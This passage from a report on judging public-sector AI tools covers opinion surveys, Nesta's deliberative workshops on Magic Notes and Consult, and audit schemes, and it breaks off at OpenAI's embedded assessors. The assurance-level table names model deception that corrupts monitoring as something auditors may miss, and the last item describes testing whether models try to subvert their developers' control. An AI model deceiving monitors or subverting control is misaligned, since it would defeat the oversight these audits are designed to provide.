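The 0.2-point gain is still worrying because it came entirely from promises, as neither the committee nor the mine existed. If a hospital writes the survey's description of its own AI tool, a paragraph about strong oversight will probably raise the score whether or not the oversight works. Someone outside the hospital should write the description and check that each safeguard it mentions is in place.

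### Asking about AI in general

Some ratings cover a whole industry. GlobeScan's *Industries Ranked by Social License to Operate* (2026) takes the share of people around the world who rate a sector's social performance favourably and subtracts the share who rate it below average or among the very worst. Technology and computing score +26, healthcare +24 and mining −5. A company that sells AI to hospitals belongs to two of the most popular sectors, but these ratings don't measure what people think of its product.

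Nesta's *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust* reports an Opinium survey of 2,050 UK adults, conducted from 19 to 21 November 2025 and weighted to match the population. When asked to choose between two views, 41% leaned towards the view that AI is dangerous or unproven and should stay out of the public sector, while 29% leaned towards the view that it can be transformative and should be widely adopted. Only 23% agreed that public bodies will use AI responsibly. The choice between the two views was crude because each combined an opinion about the technology with an opinion about policy. Someone who thinks AI is unproven and therefore wants careful trials would have had to pick a side or decline to answer, and 30% of people chose neither view.

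Answers also depended on the service.

| Service | Support AI | Oppose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 38% | 31% |
| Transport | 37% | 25% |
| Education | 36% | 30% |
| Social care | 29% | 34% |
| Defence | 28% | 37% |
| Policing and criminal justice | 28% | 38% |

For each service, neither supporters nor opponents of AI were a majority, and about a third of people neither supported nor opposed it. This is consistent with many people having no particular use of AI in mind.

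In the same poll, 52% leaned towards the view that the public must be consulted before AI comes into the public sector, while 20% thought experts were better placed to decide. Consultation was at least important to 80% of people for the health service, 78% for policing and criminal justice and 75% for pensions and benefits. On timing, 27% wanted it while a tool was being tested, and 28% after the trial but before the full rollout. The tool is easier to change during testing, but nobody can tell the public how well it worked until the trial is over. Asked which should count for more in judging an AI tool, 46% chose public support and 18% chose financial considerations.

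These figures probably overstate how much people would act on their views, since it takes little effort to tell a pollster that the public should have a say. Nesta also has an interest in the result, because it runs a scheme that assesses AI tools by public deliberation and recommends it on the same page. This interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, but a council should know about it before quoting them.

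The council with the note-taking software from the last section would learn little from this poll, in which 34% of people opposed AI in social care and 29% supported it. Yet Nesta reports that 83% of the people in its own deliberative research felt positively about social workers using a note-taker like Magic Notes. Those people had learned about the tool first, which accounts for some of the difference, but they were also answering a different question. "AI in social care" could mean software that types up a meeting or software that decides how many hours of help someone gets, and there is no way to tell what the poll's respondents had in mind.

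General attitudes have some influence on acceptance. In the letter experiment, the 46% of people who thought the environment was fragile rated every kind of project lower than other people did, whichever letter they had read. People who dislike AI will presumably rate most AI tools lower too. Such attitudes help to explain why some people are harder to please than others, but a council can't use them to work out which of two tools, or which of two ways of using one tool, the public would prefer.

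### Three accounts of one meeting

In the experiment with carers mentioned in the last section, Meers and colleagues asked about something much more specific. They recruited 1,127 carers through Prolific and excluded 25 who failed an attention check, leaving 1,102. All of them read about Alex, who has mobility problems and has asked the council for support. A social worker visits Alex at home and they talk for about an hour. Alex is nervous and at one point becomes tearful, and the social worker waits until Alex is ready to go on.

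The rest of the account varied at random between carers. In the version for 358 carers, the social worker typed notes throughout the conversation and reviewed them afterwards. In the version for 378, AI software recorded and summarised the conversation, and the social worker corrected the summary. In the version for the other 366, the social worker used the AI summary unchecked. In all three versions, the social worker then made a decision about Alex's needs.

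The carers then rated nine statements about the fairness of the process on a five-point scale. The table gives net agreement, which is the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| The process... | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| allowed Alex to express themselves | 72.7 | 64.5 | 52.0 |
| gave the social worker enough information to decide fairly | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
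| protected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| saw Alex as more than a case | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| aimed to understand Alex's situation fully | 56.8 | 44.7 | −4.1 |
| left Alex with enough control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |
| collected no more personal details than it needed | 18.4 | 8.5 | 15.0 |
| was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| was impartial | 48.8 | 45.0 | 10.7 |

Leaving out the check lowered net agreement on eight of the nine statements, including by 61 points on transparency and 57 on having enough information to decide fairly. If the survey had asked only about "AI note-taking", and half the carers had pictured a checked summary and half an unchecked one, net agreement on the fair-decision statement would have been about 14 points. This mild approval would not have reflected carers' views of either version.

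Ratings of typed notes and the checked summary were closer. Tests on the average ratings found no significant difference on six of the nine statements (Meers and colleagues count five, but list six). The checked summary did significantly worse on privacy, on treating Alex as a person and on collecting no more than necessary. A council that promised residents that checked AI notes are "as acceptable as" ordinary notes would be leaving out the result on privacy, where net agreement fell from 52.5 to 15.3. The lack of a significant difference on the other statements also doesn't show that the two were rated equally. Net agreement that Alex had enough control was 12.5 points lower for the checked summary, and the test doesn't rule out a real loss.

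The design's great strength is random assignment, which the poll lacks. But in both AI versions the software recorded the whole conversation, while the typed-notes version mentioned no recording, so the drop in privacy could be a reaction to the recording and have little to do with AI. A fourth version, in which the social worker recorded the conversation and then wrote the notes by hand, would have settled this. The two AI versions differ only in what the social worker did with the summary, so there is little doubt about what caused the gap between them. However, the unchecked version told carers outright that nobody had checked the summary, which drew their attention to an omission they would seldom notice in real life.

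The scores are weaker evidence than the gaps between them. Meers and colleagues say that their sample does not represent the population. They chose carers because carers are more likely to know the system, and about half the sample looked after someone who had had a needs assessment. But only 10% had been through one themselves, and fewer than 8% were 65 or older, although many of the people councils assess are old. Respondents were also judging what happened to Alex, and might feel differently if their own assessment were recorded. So a council should not report the checked summary's score of 42.9 as the level of support among its residents. It could reasonably cite the 57-point fall when the check was removed, and then find out whether its own residents react the same way.

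The experiment also did not test whether the notes were right. None of the accounts mentioned an error, so the carers could not judge accuracy, and they rated the checked summary well because they believed that checking works. Some of the praise rested on mistaken beliefs, such as one enthusiastic carer's comment that AI has "no bias", and a council should not want its approval to depend on these.

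Carers could add comments at the end of the survey, and Meers and colleagues sorted these, some 45,800 words in all, into four attitudes. Enthusiasts thought the tools would improve assessments, though even they wanted a person to stay involved. Cautious adopters approved on conditions. Pragmatists had misgivings but thought the change inevitable, given how short of money social care is. Resistant carers mostly objected to AI in this setting, not to AI everywhere, because they believed it could not pick up tone or distress. A yes-or-no question would have grouped the resigned pragmatists with the enthusiasts.

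The cautious adopters' conditions are the most useful finding for a council, because it could meet them. They wanted the person being assessed to consent to the recording, and a human to make the decision. Many also thought the person should be able to see the summary and correct it, an option none of the three accounts included. One carer asked whether Alex would get a copy, but in a survey there is nobody to answer such questions.

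## Running a public deliberation on one AI tool

In a deliberation, people learn about a tool and discuss it before they give their views, so they can ask questions that a survey would leave unanswered. Deliberative polling is a form of deliberation that ends with a poll. The organisers recruit a broadly representative group, give them balanced information, have them talk in small groups, and then ask everyone the same questions. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in the late 1980s to estimate what the public would think about an issue if people had time to look into it.

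Nesta has adapted the method to judge one AI tool at a time. In 2025, it piloted its AI Social Readiness process twice, in 36 workshops with 281 people. One pilot covered Consult, which the UK government's Incubator for AI built to sort the public's responses to government consultations into themes. The other covered Magic Notes, the note-taker for social workers.

### From documents to a label

In the process set out in Nesta's *The AI Social Readiness process*, an independent AI expert first compares existing documents about the tool with a standard list of risks, such as inaccuracy, unfair outcomes and leaks of personal data. Staff use this assessment to write scripts for short videos. The video explaining what AI is stays the same for every tool, while those about how the tool works, its risks and its safeguards are new each time. Nesta's staff, an AI expert and the tool's developer check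 the new scripts for accuracy and balance.

Next come the workshops, which each last about three and a half hours and have seven or eight participants, either online or in person in London, Manchester or Newcastle. Participants first rate how worried they are about seven risks of AI in general. They then learn how the public service works now and how the tool would fit into it, hear about the tool's benefits, its risks and what the developer is doing about them, and rate the same seven risks for this tool. After that they choose up to three safeguards that matter most to them and answer the final poll. The session includes nine discussions of five to twelve minutes, so a group talks for 45 to 108 minutes in all. In half of the Magic Notes pilot sessions, participants also put questions to an expert.

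Nesta then publishes the label, a short summary that gives five ratings, the main themes of the discussions, recommendations for the developer and advice for organisations that want to use the tool. A longer accompanying report includes the developer's response. Nesta says that public bodies should use the label alongside other information, including technical evaluations and compliance processes. This is right, because nobody tests the tool during the process. The expert's assessment is a review of documents, done to make videos, and a council should not mistake it for an audit.

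### Results of the two pilots

The table combines the ratings for Magic Notes with the ratings for Consult from Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* The remaining participants in each row were neutral.

| | Consult (144 members of the public) | Magic Notes (101 members of the public) |
|---|---|---|
| Feel positive about the tool's use | 60% (18% negative) | 83% (10% negative) |
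| Agree it will benefit the service | 67% (10% disagree) | 86% (5% disagree) |
| Agree the benefits outweigh the risks | 45% (29% disagree) | 74% (11% disagree) |
| Are comfortable with the level of risk | 42% (34% disagree) | 72% (15% disagree) |
| Are satisfied with the service as it is now | 27% (43% unsatisfied) | 13% (60% unsatisfied) |

A further 36 people who receive social care assessed Magic Notes in separate groups, and 75% of them felt positive about it.

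People liked Consult because its task was narrow and officials kept control of the themes. They doubted that it would understand sarcasm or regional slang, and some disliked relying on an American company's model. More than three-quarters were still worried about deliberate attempts to manipulate the model after hearing what the developers planned to do about them. Nesta wrote in its summary that most people were comfortable with this use of AI, yet only 42% were comfortable with the level of risk. Both statements may be fair, since 60% felt positive about the tool overall, but a department that quoted only the first would give the wrong impression.

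For Magic Notes, 89% chose human oversight as one of their three safeguards. Several groups doubted that it would last, and one person asked whether social workers busy enough to need the tool would check its notes. After an afternoon on the subject, people clearly saw the gap between official procedure and what happens in busy teams, which an auditor could miss. They also raised issues that a questionnaire would probably have missed. Some were pleased that councils delete the recordings, typically after 30 to 60 days, while others wanted them kept longer as evidence. People asked what would happen if someone refused to be recorded, and thought the tool unsuitable for some cases of abuse. One participant, a manager, admitted immediately thinking of using the time saved to give each social worker five more cases.

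The difference between the two tools is the best evidence that the process does more than produce approval. The share of people comfortable with the risk was 30 points higher for Magic Notes than for Consult, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Some of the gap may come from the samples, because the Magic Notes participants already had more trust in the public sector's use of AI. Some may also come from unhappiness with social care. If only 13% of people are satisfied with a service, many will welcome almost any help with it, and their approval might not carry over to a council whose service works well.

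### What 101 and 36 people can show

The margin of error of a percentage is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion of people who gave that answer and n is the number who took part. For 83% of 101 people, this is 1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17/101) ≈ 0.07, about 7 points either way. For 75% of 36 people, it is about 14 points. Support could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 90% among the public and from 61% to 89% among care service users.

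Those ranges are too narrow because they assume that participants answer independently. People in the same workshop hear the same arguments and may be swayed by the same confident speaker. The usual correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how much more alike answers are within a group than between groups. If ρ were 0.1, the public's margin would grow from 7 points to about 9, and the service users' from 14 to about 18.

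The correction matters for Consult because 45% of participants thought its benefits outweighed the risks and 29% disagreed. The margin of error on this 16-point lead is about 14 points if participants' answers are independent but about 18 if ρ is 0.1, in which case the lead could be due to chance.

A recruitment agency found the participants and aimed for a mix of ages, regions, ethnic groups and levels of education. This is reasonable, but the sample is not random, and no formula corrects for who took part. Participants received £70 for an online session or £90 for one in person. In the Magic Notes pilot, 22% gave their region as the North East, where about 4% of the UK's population lives.

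The calculation also affects the comparison between the public and service users. Nesta reports that it found no statistically significant differences between the two groups' ratings. The gap in positive feeling was 8 points, with a margin of about 16, so service users could be 24 points less positive than the public or 8 points more positive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 8-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need

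n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.83 × 0.17 + 0.75 × 0.25] / 0.08² ≈ 400 people.

With groups of 101 and 36, the chance was about one in six. Only a gap of around 25 points or more would have been detected reliably. Nesta compared the full five-point ratings using mixed-effects models, which use a little more of the information in the data than percentages do, but not enough to make up for having only 36 service users. The result makes a very large difference between the groups unlikely, but doesn't show that they agree.

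Two groups of 400 would take about 105 workshops of Nesta's size, nearly three times as many as it ran for both pilots, so a council is unlikely to pay for them. It can learn more from service users' sessions by using them to collect reasons and objections. Nesta's groups of service users were more likely than the others to mention mistakes in social workers' current notes. They wanted service users to help test the tool and review its summaries, and one asked why nobody had invited them to. Their ratings don't show this difference, but a council could act on it without a significance test.

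### Who supplied the facts

Participants judged Magic Notes on information that came mostly from the people who make it or had bought it. Nesta says its information came mainly from self-reported surveys and interviews in more than 50 council pilots, and from tests by engineers at Beam, the social enterprise that develops the tool. Beam also reviewed the scripts. A key factor for participants was that 93% of social workers in the pilots valued the tool and wanted to keep it. That is good evidence that social workers like the tool, but it doesn't show whether the notes were accurate or whether the people described in them would agree.

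The children's charity Coram (2025) reports that social workers in one pilot finished case notes and assessments 50–60% faster and that transcripts were more than 96% accurate, against a target of 85%. If that figure counts words, an hour's conversation of 8,000 words could still contain about 300 wrong ones, and getting "not" wrong matters more than getting "um" wrong. Transcript accuracy also doesn't measure the accuracy of the summary, which is what the social worker files. Independent evidence was scarce, and IMPACT's *Exploring the use of AI in Adult Social Care* (2026) notes concerns about the quality and independence of the evidence in this field. A review described in the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* found that AI note-taking in healthcare sometimes misses vital information.

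Nesta had good reason to involve Beam, since a developer can correct errors about its own product. An outside expert also read the material, and participants heard about risks as well as benefits. But reviewers can only confirm that a script matches the documents. If nobody has measured how often the summaries leave something out, even a balanced video cannot include that rate.

Participants could not have noticed such a gap themselves. They rated the quality of the deliberation at 4.7 out of 5, but this score combines three statements about whether everyone could contribute, whether people with different opinions could explain them, and whether group members paid attention to one another. None of the statements is about the information participants were given. A council could cheaply improve the procedure by having an independent tester run the tool on recorded meetings with a range of accents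 and reporting the error rates in the video.

### Asking after the decision

Several groups in the Magic Notes pilot said the exercise would have meant more before anyone decided to deploy the tool, which over 100 councils were already piloting. Nesta passed this on as advice to councils. In its polling, 77% of UK adults thought it important or essential to consult the public before an AI tool is rolled out in social care. Residents in a University of Cambridge dialogue on AI in local government wanted a say at every stage, from setting priorities to monitoring.

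The timing limits what the result could change. Nesta says the process ensures that the public has "a decisive voice", but the label is advisory and has no pass mark. Both labels carry the same statement that the ratings suggest "overall public satisfaction" with the tool in its current form, although only 42% were comfortable with Consult's risks, compared with 72% for Magic Notes. It is unclear what ratings would have led Nesta to write something different.

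Both developers accepted all the recommendations. The Incubator for AI was still testing Consult before a wider release, so it had more room to act. It said it would search thoroughly for ways to manipulate the model and keep testing alternatives to OpenAI's model. Beam welcomed the proposals to involve service users, offer top-up training and add features that encourage careful review, but said it had already been working on many of them. It pointed out that social workers can dictate notes after a meeting if recording is inappropriate, and that each part of a summary links to the matching part of the recording.

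Beam could answer only for itself, though. Councils decide whether managers spot-check summaries, what happens when someone refuses consent, and whether the hours saved go to people who need care or to bigger caseloads. These were among the public's main conditions, but the label doesn't commit councils to meeting them. A council could run its own deliberation before signing a contract and publish its answer to each condition next to the ratings.

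A second panel on the same kind of tool had the same problem. According to Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* (2026), 41 people discussed "AI scribes", which write up medical consultations, in a March 2026 dialogue. They read and commented on information online, then met for a one-day workshop. Few had heard of AI scribes, and they were frustrated to learn that parts of the NHS already used them. They wanted patients to know about the software and be able to opt out, clinicians to have discretion in sensitive consultations such as those about domestic abuse, and managers to carry out audits and spot checks. They also thought the NHS, rather than its suppliers, should be responsible for the quality of the notes, and called for national oversight.

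Most of these conditions match what the Magic Notes groups asked for, even though the NHS dialogue had different organisers, used a different format and covered health instead of social care. This agreement makes the conditions more credible than any single percentage from either exercise. However, a healthcare AI firm, Newton's Tree, commissioned the NHS dialogue, which weakens the evidence.

### Trust that rises during the session

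Nesta asked participants at the start and end of each workshop whether they trusted public sector organisations to use AI responsibly. Agreement rose from 34% to 45% in the Consult pilot and from 46% to 58% in the Magic Notes pilot, where the figures for this question include service users. Each rise was a net change of about 16 people.

There are several possible reasons for the rise. People may have learned that the public sector is more careful than they had feared. They may have been responding to the tool, which had a human check and made no decisions. Or they may have felt better about the public sector because it had asked for their opinion, as one Consult participant said. In that case the deliberation itself caused the rise, and the millions of people whose councils use Magic Notes but who did not take part would have no reason to trust their council more than before.

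To separate these explanations, the organisers need a control group. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), including Fishkin, used one in a deliberative poll in Norway, reported in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*. They drew 24,001 people at random from the population register and persuaded 207 to attend. Of these, 118 discussed AI in the public sector, while the control group of 89 spent a similar day discussing carbon capture and storage. Before and after, both groups rated their support for three uses of AI from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly). The paper's supplement gives the averages.

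| Use of AI | Discussed AI: before → after | Discussed carbon storage: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where refugees settle | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 |
| Choosing which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 |
| Deciding on parole | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 |

Support for using AI in refugee settlement rose by 0.94 of a point among people who deliberated about AI and by 0.07 among those who deliberated about carbon storage, a difference of nearly 0.9. The effects on the other two uses were similar, and average opinion on parole went from mild opposition to mild support. Both groups were consulted, paid attention to and polled twice, so the content of the AI sessions must have caused most of the rise.

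This makes it more likely that Nesta's participants also responded to what they learned. It is not conclusive, because the Norwegian questions were about support for particular uses, while Nesta's was about trust in the public sector, which being consulted might affect more. The control group also could not show whether the material was balanced, since a one-sided briefing would have produced a rise too. The 207 people who came were more educated than those who did not, with 61% having higher education against 36%, although weighting the results by age, gender and county made almost no difference.

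A control group is practical even in a larger exercise. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States deliberated and 273 others served as controls. Nesta could have asked a similar control group its trust question twice, three and a half hours apart. The Norwegian design, in which half of the participants deliberate about something unrelated to AI, would be better still.

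The ratings of Magic Notes have no baseline, because participants could hardly rate a tool they had not heard of and Nesta asked how they felt about it only at the end. Nesta did ask about risks twice, first for AI tools in general and then for a note-taker with a human check. Concern was much lower the second time, which Beam took as a sign that its safeguards work, but it would probably have fallen even with ordinary safeguards. Nesta could have read out a two-sentence description of the tool at the start of each session and asked for a first reaction.

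It is also unclear whether the process is meant to measure public confidence or to build it. Kathy Peach, who directs the Nesta centre that runs the workshops, writes in *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision* that the technology may be ready for public services but the "social license" to use it is missing. In Nesta's press release, she presents the workshops as "a way to build public confidence and trust". An organisation that sees low support as an obstacle to adoption has some reason to be pleased when support rises, however honestly it runs the sessions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, funded the project, so Nesta did not depend on the developers for money, but its advisory group included people from Beam and the Incubator for AI.

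### Speaking for people who were not there

Deliberative polls of any size face a further objection. If discussion changes the participants' minds, they no longer think as the rest of the public does, and the rest may not feel represented by them. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* attributes this objection to the philosopher Cristina Lafont. It replies that a deliberative poll represents what the whole public would think under good conditions, and that everybody had a chance of being selected. The reply is sound, but it makes the result a claim about a hypothetical public. In Nesta's national poll, only 29% of the actual public supported AI in social care.

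Publicity tends to lose this distinction. Beam's *How the UK public feels about social workers using Notes*, which its chief executive published in April 2026 after the company had shortened the product's name, attributes the 83% to 137 members of the public and people who access social care. The figure comes from the general public alone. Including the service users lowers it only to about 81%, but Beam's version omits the lower rating from the people the notes are about. The article also concludes that the UK public supports AI in social care under certain conditions, such as responsible design and human judgement. Social Enterprise UK's *Public backs use of Beam’s AI tool in social care* repeated the 83% and reported that 65,000 practitioners in more than 200 organisations were using the tool.

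Beam did report the public's worries about accuracy and overreliance, and its article links to the full report. A council citing the result to its residents could say that after three and a half hours of information, drawn largely from the developer and its customers, 83 of 100 people felt positive about a version of the tool in which a social worker checks every summary.

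## Choosing a technical audit or certification scheme

The people who judged Magic Notes in Nesta's workshops had to rely on information that came mostly from its developer and customers. An independent audit can supply better information, but the available schemes examine different things. A buyer comparing them needs to know what a pass certifies, who assesses the system, what the assessor can see, and what happens when a system fails.

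### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in December 2023, for how an organisation manages AI. An organisation that follows it writes an AI policy, makes named people responsible, assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people, monitors the results and corrects problems. An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality and record-keeping, and an organisation may omit a control if it justifies this in writing.

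ISO writes the standard but does not issue certificates. A company hires a certification body, whose auditors read the company's policies and procedures, then interview staff and check records to see whether people follow them. The company has to correct any major failure before it gets a certificate. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year, and the certification body can suspend or withdraw it.

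A pass means the auditor found that the company has a working system for managing AI. It gives no direct information about any model's error rate, because the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. For example, a supplier whose note-taker puts a serious error into 1% of drafts would fail if it had no documentation, while one with a 5% rate could pass if its managers had assessed the errors, decided the rate was tolerable, recorded the decision and kept monitoring.

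Kim and colleagues class the standard among tools that organisations use mainly to govern themselves. An outside certifier checks the work, but the company decides how much risk is acceptable. The certificate is still useful to a buyer, since a certified supplier ought to know its own error rates and notice when they change. A council should ask for those figures and check which products and departments the certificate covers, because the supplier chooses its scope.

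### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with products more directly. Before selling a system that the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. A pass means the system was judged to meet the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no single error rate for every system, but the provider must state the accuracy it claims. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including hiring, education and access to public benefits. It also covers systems that triage emergency patients, like the hospital tool in earlier sections.

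For most Annex III systems, the provider assesses itself. It checks its own documentation and quality management against the Act, signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database. Biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the EU's approved standards. Many products that already needed a notified body under other laws, such as medical devices, also need one under the Act. A hospital should find out which route its supplier took, because a declaration of conformity may rest on an outside examination or on the supplier's own assessment.

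A notified body can see the provider's technical documentation and its training and testing data. It can demand access to the model itself only when other ways of checking have proved insufficient. If it refuses a certificate, the provider cannot lawfully sell the system. With self-assessment, the provider may never disclose a bad result. The main safeguard is that regulators can later demand the documents, order the system off the market and impose fines.

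None of this binds the providers of high-risk systems yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release announced in June that members had approved measures to simplify the law. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system kept its original date and has applied since 2 August 2026.

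Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time. Raposo objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, which a delay does not fix. The delay creates a different problem for buyers, because suppliers of hiring tools do not need a declaration of conformity until December 2027, and any they offer before then is voluntary.

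### New York's hiring-tool audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

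The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the rates are 30% and 21%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so no tool can fail the audit, and an employer can publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool. The city can fine employers only for skipping the audit, not publishing its results or failing to notify candidates, and the fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

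The ratio is also a narrow measure. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 for every group but would be useless for finding good workers. The law also doesn't require ratios for age or disability. Auditors usually work from records of past selections and need not examine the model. These records may combine several employers' data, so a ratio of 0.9 across twenty employers could hide a ratio of 0.6 at one of them.

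The compliance studies are discouraging. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may have been exempt, because the rules cover only tools that carry a lot of weight in a decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is in breach or exempt, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

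Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective regime. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies thought their tools were exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

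Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When they rang the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department. The small number of complaints from the public is therefore poor evidence that employers comply.

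The law's main achievement is that it makes employers publish a specific number. A European self-assessment may be much broader, but applicants will rarely see any figures from it. New York's experience suggests that the requirement does little when employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

### A prototype for third-party assurance

Kim and colleagues designed their framework partly in response to such failures and set five requirements for it. It should examine both the process of building a system and the results, cover every stage of the system's life and everyone with a part in it, give assessors clear instructions, produce concrete recommendations, and have evidence that it is usable and effective. They argue that existing tools rarely meet all five requirements and most often lack the last.

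The prototype includes interviews, a rubric of good practice, a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage, and a report template. The assessor checks the matrix in the interviews. The assessment does not result in a certificate. The owner of a weak system receives a list of improvements and decides whether to make them.

The researchers tried the prototype on the document-tagging tool and the housing tool described earlier, and interviewed six practitioners with experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the framework is sound and comprehensive, works in different organisations and finds problems particular to each system. The trials also showed that assessors need flexibility in applying it, and that the timing of an assessment matters, because a fault found after release may have been much cheaper to fix at the design stage.

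These results show that the method is practicable, but they don't establish its effectiveness, which Kim and colleagues define as the extent to which one can establish that using the framework causes the desired effects, such as diagnosing faults. The framework's own designers ran both trials without a comparison group, so an ordinary review by a competent engineer might have found the same problems. The six practitioners were independent of the team, but they mostly gave opinions on how usable and effective the framework looked. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies. Until someone runs them, a public body could reasonably use the prototype as a checklist, but shouldn't treat a good report as proof of safety.

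### Assurance levels for frontier models

General-purpose models are harder to audit because the company that builds one knows far more about it than anyone else and has good reasons to keep some of that knowledge secret. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors of the most capable models should state how much confidence their work justifies, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ mainly in how much auditors have to rely on what the company tells them.

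| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of training logs; incident records; interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment |
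| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any decision or process | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several separately chosen teams; tamper-evident records; short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, a typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could add that they had rerun some of the company's own tests, got the same results, and confirmed that the model they tested is the one on sale. An AAL-3 auditor could rule out large undisclosed training runs, because they would have a continuous view of the company's computing. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as checking compliance with a treaty between rival states.

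Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and say the leading companies should reach AAL-2 soon. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year, and the techniques they require were not ready when the paper was published. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of assessment and would benefit if companies had to buy more of it. This conflict of interest is a reason to treat the recommendations with care, but it doesn't affect the descriptions of what each kind of access can reveal.

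An assurance level measures how thoroughly the auditor investigated, so an AAL-3 audit could still find serious problems. Buyers should ask for both the level and the auditor's conclusion.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two of the leading developers let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, six METR staff have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, and it decides whether a piece of information falls into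 one of them.

METR used its access to study how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's main benchmark index, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates from other methods of analysis ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

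Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions, and could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

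The public still learned something new from METR's access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's own reading of one indicator was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement, which is some evidence that the promise not to veto findings is real.

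OpenAI chose four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a separate task and its own terms:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone would notice.
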